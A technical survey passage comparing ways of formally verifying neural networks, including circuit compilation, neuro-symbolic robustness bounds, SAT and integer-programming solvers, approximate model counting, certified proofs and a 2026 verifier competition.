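Park and colleagues acknowledge that logic gate networks lag behind conventional neural networks, and adding more gates doesn't easily close the gap. When they widened a standard network of this type, many of the new trees were near-copies of existing ones, and accuracy levelled off. Their own design, which has several groups of trees and a small circuit that picks one group for each image, gained more from extra width, but extra layers still didn't help.

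Size may be the more serious problem for verification. The largest networks in the solver experiments had 900 gates. The smallest MNIST network in the table has almost 18 times as many, and the most accurate one has nearly 600 times as many. Simplification helps somewhat, since Wang and colleagues reduced their 520,000 gates to 228,000 operations. Kresse and colleagues leave complex image classification for later, so their run times are weak evidence of whether a solver could handle the accurate image networks.

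### Compiling only some of the decisions

Someone who can't accept lower accuracy could keep an ordinary network for the difficult cases and use small, compilable networks for the rest. Brassart and Simon propose this for yes-or-no decisions in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*. They found that the average time to turn a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons into an OBDD rose from 3.5 seconds with 15 inputs to 2,693 seconds with 25. They therefore leave the main network uncompiled and train several small networks alongside it. The system answers "yes" if the main network or any of the small ones does.

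Under this rule, some properties of a small network also hold for the whole system. Suppose a small network's OBDD shows that it ignores gender, and the network answers "yes" for a certain applicant. It would also answer "yes" if the applicant's gender were different, and nothing in the system can overrule that answer. The same reasoning applies to robustness if the small network answers "yes" throughout a region. When all the small networks answer "no", the main network decides, and these properties are not guaranteed.

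The table shows the share of the system's yes-decisions that the small networks covered. It also gives F1 scores, which combine the share of yes-decisions that are correct with the share of true yes-cases that the system finds. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Data set | Binary features | Covered by one small network | Covered by three | F1, combined system | F1, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
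| Compas | 18 | 75% | 87% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes | 29 | 87% | 97% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Titanic | 16 | 80% | 95% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Adult | 113 | 94% | 97% | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The scores come from systems with three small networks and a slightly different training setting. The loss is at most 0.03, but the ordinary networks in this comparison were also limited to binary features, which makes them less accurate according to Brassart and Simon. High coverage can also mean that the main network contributes little. In one set-up on the Diabetes data, the small networks produced all the yes-decisions.

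Brassart and Simon write that they can formally analyse over 94% of decisions, but that figure is for yes-decisions on Adult, their best case. Decisions that can be analysed can still be wrong. With one small network, they report false-positive rates between 15% on Titanic and 32% on Diabetes, and the main network can't correct any of these errors. Training can penalise a wrong "yes" more heavily, but with a penalty of 25 the system answered "no" almost every time. It is also unclear how easily the small networks for Adult can be compiled, since that data set has 113 binary features and the timed compilations stopped at 25 features.

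The method can't prove specifications that require a "no", such as "never approve an applicant without an income", because the main network could approve such an applicant even if no small network does. For these specifications, the compiled diagrams can only be used to find violations. If a small network answers "yes" to a forbidden input, the whole system violates the specification on that input, so counting these inputs gives a lower bound on the system's violations.

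## What is gained when only the specification is compiled?

Brassart and Simon compiled small networks but not the main one. In a neuro-symbolic system, researchers don't have to compile any network. The networks turn raw inputs such as images into probabilities for a few symbols, for example "this digit is a 3" or "the light is red". A logical component then combines these probabilities into the probability of an answer. Researchers compile only the logic, so the size of the circuit depends on the rules and the number of symbols, not on the number of pixels, weights or layers.

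### From rules to sums and products

A standard test for these systems is to add two handwritten digits. Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, write the logic in two lines. The first states that a network supplies a probability for each of the ten digits an image could show. The second states that two images have the sum Z if their digits add up to Z. Let aᵢ be the probability that the first image shows the digit i, and bᵢ the same for the second image. Four pairs of digits add up to 3, so

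P(sum = 3) = a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀.

This is an arithmetic circuit, made by replacing each "and" in a d-DNNF with a product and each "or" with a sum. The result is exact if the two images' digits are independent.

Suppose the images show a 1 and a 2, and the network assigns zero probability to all other digits. If a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0.2, b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 0.8, the probability that the digits add up to 3 is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. New images, or a retrained network, change only the numbers that go into the circuit. Researchers originally wanted to reuse the circuit this way for training, which evaluates it thousands of times. Its sums and products are differentiable, so gradient descent can train the network on examples labelled only with the correct total of the two digits.

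### Robustness of the whole system

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the final probability can change if each pixel changes by at most ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) had already sought end-to-end guarantees of this kind for systems that combine network outputs through weighted logical rules.

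In the main example that Manginas and colleagues use, two networks receive the same dashcam image. One gives the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules are that the vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it accelerates exactly when it doesn't brake. The compiled circuit computes the probability that both rules hold:

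p = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front)).

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, p is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. An image is robust if p stays above 0.5 for every permitted change. The compiled logic here is the specification, whereas in the addition task it is the part of the system that produces the answer.

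A high p means the two networks are consistent with each other, which is a weaker property than safe driving. If the first network fails to detect a red light and outputs 0.05 for both of its probabilities, the second can give accelerating a probability of 1 and p will still be about 0.9.

### Exact bounds are still hard to compute

Once bound propagation has produced a range for each network output, the verifier still has to find the lowest and highest values the circuit can reach within those ranges. No product in the circuit contains the same probability twice, so the result is linear in each probability when the others are fixed. The lowest and highest values therefore occur with every probability at one end of its range. With n outputs, there are 2^n combinations of ends to check. Two images of digits give 20 outputs and about a million combinations, and five give 50 outputs and about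 10^15 combinations.

Manginas and colleagues conclude that computing exact bounds is NP-hard even after compilation. Without compilation, they call it NP^#P-hard, which roughly means that the verifier has to search through candidates and solve a counting problem for each one. Compilation does the counting in advance, but the verifier still has to search through the candidates.

Their argument mostly describes searching through the ends of the ranges, which shows only that one method is slow. A short reduction from the max-cut problem confirms their conclusion. The max-cut problem is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A circuit can pick an edge at random and output 1 if the two nodes it connects have different values. Even an OBDD can do this with at most four decision nodes per edge. If each graph node's probability of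 having the value 1 may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the circuit's highest possible probability of outputting 1 is the largest share of edges that any division can cut. Computing that share is NP-hard, so computing exact bounds is too.

### Bounding the sum by hand

Manginas and colleagues therefore settle for approximate bounds. They attach the circuit to the networks' outputs and save the whole system as a single computation graph in ONNX, a file format that most network verifiers accept. They can do this because the circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications. The verifier uses interval bound propagation, which makes one pass through the graph and computes limits on each operation's output from the limits on its inputs. These limits always contain the true range, but they can be too wide.

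To see why, suppose in the digit example that small changes to the images let a₁ vary between 0.6 and 0.9 and b₂ between 0.7 and 0.9, while all digits other than 1 and 2 remain impossible. Then a₂ is 1 − a₁ and b₁ is 1 − b₂.

| Part of the circuit | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| a₁b₂ | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| (1 − a₁)(1 − b₂) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| P(sum = 3) | 0.43 | 0.93 |

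Checking the four combinations of endpoints gives 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.82, so the true range is 0.54 to 0.82. The probability of 3 never falls below 0.5, but interval bound propagation can't prove this because its lower bound is 0.43. It gets that bound by using a₁ = 0.6 in the first product and a₁ = 0.9 in the second, though a₁ can't have both values at once.

The wider limits are still enough to prove a weaker specification, that 3 remains the most likely sum. The only other possible sums are 2 and 4, and interval bound propagation gives upper bounds of 0.27 and 0.36 on their probabilities.

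Decision diagrams are prone to this problem because each node has the form "if x then this, else that". If both branches have probability 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever x is. But if x can be anything between 0 and 1, interval bound propagation gives bounds of 0 and 1.

Even an exact search of the circuit has a second source of looseness. In the driving example, both networks process the same image, but each has its own separate range of outputs. The search can therefore combine the highest probability of a red light with the lowest probability of braking, even if no single change to the image produces both.

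### How much could be verified?

To test their method on larger circuits, Manginas and colleagues had a system add between two and six MNIST digits. Its network has two convolutional and two ordinary layers and recognises 98% of single digits. They compared interval bound propagation through the whole graph with a hybrid method that uses interval bound propagation only for the network and Gurobi, an optimisation solver, to compute exact bounds for the circuit. The table shows the results for ε = 0.001, with bounds on the probability of the correct sum averaged over the test set.

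| Digits added | Limits, hybrid | Limits, one graph | Robust, hybrid | Robust, one graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.981 | 0.871–0.982 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.972 | 0.815–0.974 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 0.764–0.962 | 0.763–0.965 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 0.731–0.928 | 0.716–0.958 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The looser circuit bounds give only slightly worse results here, although the gap widens with five digits. Part of the decline in both columns comes from recognition errors rather than verification. A network with 98% accuracy recognises five digits in a row only about 90% of the time, and a wrong sum can't count as robust.

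The difference in running time was much larger. The single-graph method used one thread and always finished within the 72-hour limit set for each experiment. The hybrid, whose solver could use up to 1,024 threads, verified no examples at ε = 0.01 with five or six digits, and less than 5% of them at ε = 0.001 with six digits.

Manginas and colleagues also tried the solver Marabou. It lacked some of the operations needed for the full system, so they ran it only on the digit network. It took 314 seconds per image on average, several orders of magnitude longer than their method took for the whole system. But Marabou solves the problem exactly, whereas interval bound propagation can fail to verify a robust image.

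The driving test used real dashcam footage from the ROAD-R data set. Each image has 240 by 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 input values, almost 300 times as many as the largest network that Zhang and colleagues compiled had. Both networks have six layers, with accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%.

| ε | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images verified as robust | 96.82% | 92.68% | 82.64% | 6.21% | 0% |

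Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image, but the permitted changes were extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. Every ε in the table is smaller than that, so the guarantees cover slight numerical noise but no other 8-bit image.

The compiled logic had little to do with this. Manginas and colleagues report that exact circuit bounds gave nearly identical results, because the driving circuit is tiny and most of the looseness in the bounds builds up in the networks. The experiment can't show how many of the unverified images are fragile. The researchers suggest tighter bound propagation and training the networks to be easier to verify.

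### Rules that no compiler can handle

A circuit compiled from the specification alone can still be large, because even simple rules can be hard to compile. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) uses Sudoku as a test. The rules for a 9-by-9 board consist of 810 conditions, each requiring two cells to contain different digits. The difficulty comes from combining these conditions, since each is trivial to compile on its own.

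| Board | Valid boards | Can it be compiled exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 288 | yes, even as an SDD |
| 6 by 6 | 28,200,960 | only by compilers such as D4, not as an SDD |
| 9 by 9 | about 6.67 × 10^21 | not by any known compiler |

D4 succeeds on the middle board because its circuits don't have to follow a single vtree, though this also makes them harder to combine with more rules.

When exact compilation fails, a common shortcut is to compile the conditions separately and multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. On a randomly filled 9-by-9 Sudoku board, two given cells differ with probability 8/9. Treating all 810 such conditions as independent gives an estimate of about 7 × 10^35 valid boards, which is too high by a factor of about 10^14. The shortcut can also give an estimate that is too low. When *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* applied it to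 groups of conditions compiled as SDDs, the estimate was close to zero. A verifier can't use such estimates because it needs bounds that are certain to contain the true probability.

The study's own method represents the conditions as tensor trains, joins them, and compresses the result whenever it grows too large. Its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those from the independence shortcut. Compression changes the final probability by at most ε, the square root of the summed squared errors over all possible boards. In principle, a verifier could widen its limits by that amount. But there are 9^81 possible boards, so even tiny errors on each can push ε above 1, where it no longer constrains a probability. Some heavily compressed versions also came close to the correct number of valid 9-by-9 boards while failing to tell valid boards from invalid ones.

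Good results in training don't show that such approximations are accurate. Networks trained with the independence shortcut still learned to recognise about 99% of the Sudoku digits. The shortcut did worse on long addition, where the digit carried out of one column must equal the digit carried into the next. A program that treats the columns as independent allows these carried digits to differ.

### Faster circuits and checked circuits

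A compiled circuit can still be slow to evaluate, because its connections are irregular and programs usually process one node at a time. *KLAY* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) rearranges circuits to suit graphics processors. It sorts the nodes into layers by their distance from the inputs and adds pass-through nodes so that each layer depends only on the one before. The processor can then compute a whole layer at once. *KLAY* also merges identical parts, including parts that appear in different circuits, such as the circuits for the 19 possible sums of two digits.

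The largest circuit in Maene and colleagues' neuro-symbolic tests, used to find low-weight paths across a 12-by-12 map from the game Warcraft, has over a million nodes. Processing it node by node, a forward and backward pass for 128 examples took 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and 18.9 seconds on a graphics processor. Processing the circuit layer by layer took the graphics processor 1.6 milliseconds, less than the 2.8 milliseconds it needed for the neural network. The layered layout should also speed up interval bound propagation, which also passes through the circuit once, but they measured only training.

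Faster evaluation doesn't make the circuits smaller. The circuits for adding two numbers of one, two and three digits had 776, 12,660 and 1,015,867 nodes. A better circuit structure may help more than better hardware. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, SDDs scale well to much longer numbers if their vtree follows the carries from column to column.

A guarantee about the whole system also depends on the circuit being correct, since a compiler error would distort every later probability. Dubrovin and colleagues' engine checks each circuit C against the formula φ from which it was compiled. A solver must prove that every input satisfying φ also satisfies C, and vice versa, and a separate step checks these proofs. The check doesn't cover the earlier translation of the user's program into φ, nor does it establish that the circuit is deterministic and decomposable.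 For those two properties, the engine relies on how it builds circuits.

In tests on small programs, the check took 98.8% to 99.4% of the time needed to produce a circuit. When the engine learned digit addition from 512 images, the first round of training took 71.7 seconds, including compilation and checking, and later rounds took 0.25 seconds each. This delay matters little over thousands of images, but it is significant for a single question. On five small programs, ProbLog2, an established system that doesn't make this check, answered 45 to 100 times faster. These figures come from a white paper by the company that develops the engine.

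### Translating a specification into solver queries

Verification researchers also use "compile" for a translation that makes no question easier to answer. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler that translates human-readable specifications into queries in VNN-LIB, the standard input format of network verifiers. The compiler is part of a tool called Vehicle.

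VNN-LIB queries can mention only a network's own inputs and outputs, but people often describe a problem in other terms. Suppose a specification concerns two positive quantities, a₀ and a₁, but the network receives their sum x₀ and their difference x₁. The compiler solves for the original quantities, giving a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2, and then rewrites "a₀ and a₁ are positive" as conditions on x₀ and x₁. A user can therefore write conditions in metres per second even if the network expects rescaled numbers. If a specification should hold for all inputs, the compiler also negates it for the solver.

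This translation is fast. The compiler turned all ten properties of ACAS Xu, a standard aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds on a laptop processor. For robustness and monotonicity, the time grew only linearly up to 6,000 inputs. The translation is fast because it leaves answering the queries to the solver. Each query is a yes-or-no question that may still be NP-hard.

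There are two main restrictions. The compiler must be able to recover the user's quantities from the network's inputs. A specification also can't nest "for all" inside "there exists", or the reverse, because solvers can't handle such queries.

Daggitt and colleagues also note that few network solvers accept non-linear conditions. Requiring two digits to sum to 3 with a probability above 0.5 is non-linear, because it multiplies one network output by another. Manginas and colleagues avoid this problem by placing the compiled circuit inside the computation graph. The multiplications then become part of the system being verified, and the solver only has to check whether a single output can fall to 0.5 or below.

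## How does compilation compare with solvers and bound propagation?

Most verifiers start from scratch for every question and produce nothing that can be queried again. The main alternatives to compilation are satisfiability solving, integer programming, bound propagation and approximate counting. They differ in which questions they answer and how certain the answers are.

### Searching for one violation

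A SAT solver looks for values of 0 and 1 that make a logical formula true. In verification, the formula is true when the input is in the region, every neuron follows its rule and the output violates the specification. The solver guesses a value for one variable, derives the values that follow, and continues until it has a complete assignment or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. If it reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess, no violation exists.

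The example neuron outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. To check the property "if A is 1, the output is 1", the solver looks for an input where A is 1 and the output is 0. An output of 0 allows at most one true literal, and A is already true, so B must be 0 and C must be 1. The solver therefore finds the only violation, 101, without guessing. In a network with several layers, few values follow this directly, and the search can take exponential time.

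Most SAT solvers accept only clauses, and translating neurons into clauses produces very large formulas. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that a network with a few hundred neurons can turn into millions of variables and clauses. They say Jia and Rinard's solver MiniSatCS avoids this by reasoning about whole neurons, as in the example, and could therefore handle networks with thousands of neurons.

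Integer programming uses linear inequalities instead of clauses. If s is the number of true literals and y is the neuron's output, the example neuron becomes s ≥ 2y and s ≤ 1 + 2y. The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. If this relaxed problem has no violation, the original has none either. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and repeats the process with that variable set to 0 and then to 1. The relaxation can be loose. When s is 1, the true output is 0, but the inequalities allow any y up to 0.5, and this slack can build up from layer to layer. However, an integer program can minimise a quantity, so it can directly find the smallest number of flipped pixels that changes a label.

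One can also express the inequalities as energy penalties for an Ising machine, a device that searches for low-energy states of many interacting two-valued units. The machine may find a violation, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

### Bounding the output and splitting the region

Bound propagation computes limits on the network's output that hold across the whole input region, instead of searching for a particular input. For example, the ReLU network from an earlier section has h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and output h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose the specification is that the output is never negative for x between 0 and 1.5.

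With simple intervals, h₁ is between 0 and 1.5 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.5, so the output is between −1 and 1.5. This doesn't prove the specification. The lower limit combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which no single x produces.

Splitting the region at x = 1 solves the problem. Below 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is at least 0. Above 1, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the output is again at least 0.

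Linear bound propagation proves the specification without a split by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the input instead of a fixed number. On this region, h₂ never exceeds x/3, the line through its values at the two endpoints. So the output is at least x − 2x/3 = x/3, which is never negative.

Larger networks usually need both techniques. A branch-and-bound verifier computes linear bounds, discards every part of the region where they prove the specification, and splits the rest by input range or by whether a neuron is on or off. This resembles compiling a ReLU network into a decision structure, except that the verifier stops splitting a part once the bounds settle it, and doesn't need to keep it afterward. Graphics processors can also compute bounds for many parts at once.

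### Estimating a count with random parity constraints

None of these methods counts violations by itself. Baluta and colleagues' tool NPAQ, which Zhang and colleagues compared with BNNQuanalyst, estimates the count by passing its clauses to the approximate counter ApproxMC.

The counter adds random parity constraints. Some require an odd number of 1s among a randomly chosen set of variables, and others require an even number. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions, so after enough constraints a SAT solver can list all that are left. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the counter estimates the original total as n × 2^m.

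The example neuron outputs 1 for the inputs 010, 100, 110 and 111. Requiring an odd number of 1s among A and B leaves 010 and 100, which gives the correct estimate of 2 × 2 = 4. Requiring an odd number of 1s among all three variables leaves three inputs, which gives an estimate of 3 × 2 = 6. The counter repeats the procedure and takes the median to reduce the effect of such bad draws.

The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. NPAQ defaults to ε = 0.8, which allows a factor of 1.8, and δ = 0.2. The guarantee holds even when violations are extremely rare. By contrast, if one in a billion inputs violates the specification, random sampling would need about a billion inputs to find one violation.

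The translation must preserve the count. Clauses for a neuron contain helper variables, and if a helper variable can be either 0 or 1 for the same input, a naive counter counts that input twice. Baluta and colleagues therefore prove that their translation gives the correct count when the counter counts only distinct settings of the original variables.

NPAQ solved 1,025 of 1,056 test problems within 24 hours each. The problems covered 84 binarised networks with one to three hidden layers and up to 53,010 parameters. NPAQ solved 91 of the 96 problems whose input space was far too large to enumerate. Sixty of those 96 involved finding how many images containing a hidden trigger pattern, out of 2^96 possibilities, a tampered network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The other 36 involved finding how often, out of 2^66 possibilities, an income prediction changes with a person's gender,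 race or marital status.

NPAQ has the most impressive results for approximate counting. It answered three of the income questions in 16 to 20 minutes each on a network with 66 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons. BNNQuanalyst could not compile a network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons over its whole input space within eight hours. The networks and machines were different, but an approximate counter can clearly handle a huge input space without representing the function exactly.

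The tolerance visibly affects some of the published percentages. If only a person's race changes, the predicted income must stay the same, rise or fall, so the three shares should add up to 100%. For one network, NPAQ's estimates add up to 103%. Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the estimates for the three timed questions by about 10% at most, but made them take 11 to 26 times as long to compute.

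The tolerance matters more for comparisons between networks. Baluta and colleagues compared ordinary networks with versions trained to resist small changes to the image, and found that the ordinary network had fewer misclassified neighbours in 11 of 16 comparisons. If each of two estimates may be off by a factor of 1.8, the guarantee establishes which network is better only when the estimates differ by a factor of more than 3.2. None of the 16 pairs of averages differs by as much as a factor of 2, so the guarantee doesn't establish any of these rankings. The rankings could well be right, since Zhang and colleagues checked NPAQ's estimates and found them much closer to the exact counts than the guarantee requires.

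| Method | Question | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | does a violation exist? | exact if the search finishes |
| Integer programming | does a violation exist, or what is the smallest change that causes one? | exact if the search finishes, apart from rounding |
| Bound propagation alone | does the specification hold? | a proof or no answer, apart from rounding |
| Bound propagation with branching | does a violation exist? | exact if the search finishes, apart from rounding |
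| Approximate counting | how many violations are there? | within a chosen factor, with a chosen probability |
| Compilation to a decision diagram | both, and further questions | exact if the diagram fits in memory |

### A comparison on 960 counting problems

Yang and colleagues compared counters on the 960 robustness problems among Baluta and colleagues' 1,056 problems. Their tool, ApproxMC-BNN, uses the same parity constraints as ApproxMC but works with whole neurons instead of clauses. Each problem had a limit of 5,000 seconds and four gigabytes of memory, and the approximate counters used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. The average times in the table cover only solved problems and are derived from the penalised averages that Yang and colleagues report.

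| Tool | Answer | How it represents neurons | Problems solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate | directly | 868 | about 190 s |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate | as linear inequalities | 816 | about 280 s |
| ApproxMC | approximate | as clauses | 770 | about 770 s |
| Ganak | exact | as clauses | 424 | about 1,500 s |
| PBCount | exact, by compilation | as linear inequalities | 0 | – |

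The three approximate counters show how much the representation matters. They share the same basic algorithm, but the one that works directly with neurons solved 98 more problems than the one that works with clauses, and was faster on the problems it solved.

PBCount's result looks like strong evidence against compilation, since it is the only tool in the table that builds decision diagrams. *Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter* (Yang and Meel, 2023) describes how it works. PBCount turns each linear inequality into an algebraic decision diagram, which is like an OBDD except that its terminals can hold any number. It then multiplies the diagrams together in groups. Once no remaining group contains a variable, PBCount eliminates that variable by adding the diagram with the variable set to 0 to the diagram with it set to 1. When no variables are left, the diagram is a single number,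 the count.

PBCount chooses the groups and the variable order with general-purpose rules. These worked well on problems such as auctions and sensor placement, where PBCount solved 1,513 problems and the best earlier counter solved 1,013. But the rules don't account for the boundaries between a network's layers, so PBCount can't compile block by block or restrict a block to the values that the region can produce, a shortcut that BNNQuanalyst needed to succeed. Also, every neuron in a dense layer depends on every input, so PBCount can't eliminate any input until it has merged the whole layer.

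PBCount's failure therefore doesn't show how well BNNQuanalyst would have done, since Yang and colleagues left it out of their comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, BNNQuanalyst solved every problem and NPAQ did not. A direct comparison between BNNQuanalyst and ApproxMC-BNN would be more informative than either experiment. Even if PBCount had succeeded, it would have produced only a number, whereas BNNQuanalyst keeps a diagram of the inputs that can be used to answer further questions.

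Another weakness of the 960 problems is that their regions are small. Each image has 100 black or white pixels. In 600 of the problems, at most two pixels may change, so the region contains only 5,051 images. The other 360 problems allow exactly three, four or five changes, and the largest of their regions contain about 75 million images. Checking every image in such a region seems feasible for networks this small, although Baluta and colleagues describe the regions as too large for that. The largest network has about 51,000 weights, so running it on 75 million images takes about four trillion multiplications of single bits. A processor can do 64 of these at once, so the whole check should take minutes on one core.

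Plain enumeration would therefore probably have solved all 960 problems exactly within the time limit. The comparison shows which counter performs best on formulas from neural networks, but not that regions of this size require a counter or a compiler. The trigger and income problems and BNNQuanalyst's regions with trillions of images are much better tests of whether these tools are needed.

### Checking the verifier's own answers

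A verifier can have bugs too. Running the network once is enough to check a reported violation, but a report that no violation exists is harder to trust. To address this, developers of SAT solvers have the solver output a proof, which a separate and much simpler program checks.

Standard proof formats describe steps with clauses, so a solver that reasons about whole neurons can't use them. Yang and colleagues extended a proof format with steps for neurons, wrote a checker for it, and proved the checker correct down to its machine code. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, writes proofs in this format.

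Only 125 of the 960 robustness problems needed proofs, because the rest have violations. The solvers had up to 500 seconds per problem.

| Solver | How it represents neurons | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | directly | 125 | 124 |
| RoundingSat | as linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| CaDiCaL | as clauses | 77 | 77 |

RoundingSat solved nearly every problem, but the checker for its proofs often ran out of time. This limits the solver's use for certified verification.

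Certified counting is more complicated because the algorithm uses random numbers. The certificate lists the solutions that remained after the parity constraints were added and proves that there were no others. This shows that the counter followed the algorithm, but the guarantee still depends on the choices being truly random, and the estimate can still be outside the tolerance with probability δ.

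Representing neurons directly produced a count with a certificate for 832 of the 960 problems, and 827 of those certificates passed the check. Representing them with clauses produced certificates for 663 problems, but only 41 passed within the limit. The clause-based certificates are very large because they have to record the value of every helper variable in every listed solution. On the problems that both approaches certified, of which there were at most 41, the direct approach was 218 times faster.

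The checker helped Yang and colleagues find a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN during development, when they ran the benchmark problems through the certification process. When a neuron's output is 0, the solver rewrites the neuron's rule by negating its literals. After doing so, it failed to update its list of which literals to watch for changes, so it sometimes derived false conclusions about other neurons. The researchers say the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. A diagram compiler could have a similar bug, and because people reuse a compiled diagram, one mistake could affect every later answer.

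### Yes-or-no verification in 2026

The most recent evidence on yes-or-no questions comes from the July 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. Its main track had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, and 13 tools took part.

| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
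| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branching. Vibecheck, which came second, uses similar techniques, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many of the problems were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that briefly searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without branching, solved 1,551 problems, or 46% of the total.

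Size alone was not the main obstacle. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the harder benchmarks and on the largest network.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Networks trained to be provably robust | – | 60 | 38 |
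| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 |

VGGNet16 has nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as the largest network that BNNQuanalyst compiled, which has about 47,000 weights. The two results aren't directly comparable, because some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, and a yes-or-no answer is easier to obtain than a count. On the other hand, the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed images that a simple bounding method could verify, so α,β-CROWN's success rates there are lower than they would be on typical images.

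The traffic-sign networks are the most relevant here because they are binarised. α,β-CROWN found a violation in 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved that the specification holds in any of the other nine. Some of those nine may contain violations that nobody has found. Bound propagation may also work poorly with step activations, because a neuron's output jumps from one extreme to the other when it switches, and a linear bound has to cover the whole jump if the neuron might switch. BNNQuanalyst couldn't take these problems as they stand because its inputs are bits, whereas these networks read colour images with up to 12,288 brightness values.

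Wrong answers remain a problem even among experienced teams. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. A new tool, Agate, gave the most such answers, 955. Its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug that corrupted its reported counterexamples. Other errors are harder to detect. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that the specification holds in all 200 problems, while no other tool could prove more than 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. It may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the competition doesn't require tools to prove that a specification holds. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal.

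None of the competition's entrants describes compiling networks into decision diagrams. The closest is NNV, which can compute the complete set of counterexamples for some networks. Each problem asks one yes-or-no question, and a tool gets no credit for being able to answer more, so entrants have no reason to build a reusable diagram. The absence of compilers is therefore weak evidence about how well they count, but it suggests that developers don't consider compilation a good way to answer a single question about a large network.

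### When does compilation pay off?

A compiler takes C seconds to build a diagram, after which each query takes d seconds. Without the diagram, each query takes s seconds. For n queries, the total is C + nd with the diagram and ns without it, so compilation saves time when

n > C/(s − d).

Suppose, as an invented example, that compiling takes an hour (C = 3,600 seconds), a solver takes s = 10 seconds per query, and the diagram takes d = 0.01 seconds per query. Then C/(s − d) is 3,600/9.99, or about 360.4, so compiling takes less total time than the solver from the 361st query on. If s is no larger than d, compiling never saves time.

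By this rule, compiling Bertossi and León's house-price network into a circuit saved time overall after about 17 districts, at least compared with the slow method they used as a baseline.

Solvers now answer yes-or-no questions about binarised networks very quickly. CryptoMiniSat-BNN solved all 960 robustness problems in about one second each on average, and none took more than 75 seconds. BNNQuanalyst took an average of 50 to 1,086 seconds, depending on the network, to compile a region with up to five flipped pixels for networks with 100 inputs. Leaving aside differences in hardware, each diagram would have to replace at least 50 to 1,000 solver runs before it saved any time. A different image needs a new diagram, so all those queries would have to concern the same network and the region around the same image, and few users have that many yes-or-no questions about a single image.

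For counting, s is much larger, so a diagram saves time after fewer queries. If an approximate counter takes an hour and a compiler takes ten minutes, the diagram saves time on the first query, and its answer is exact. Zhang and colleagues found differences of this kind on regions with up to four flipped pixels. A diagram that covers every possible input would be better, since it could be used to answer questions about any image, but so far researchers have built such diagrams only for small or specially structured networks.

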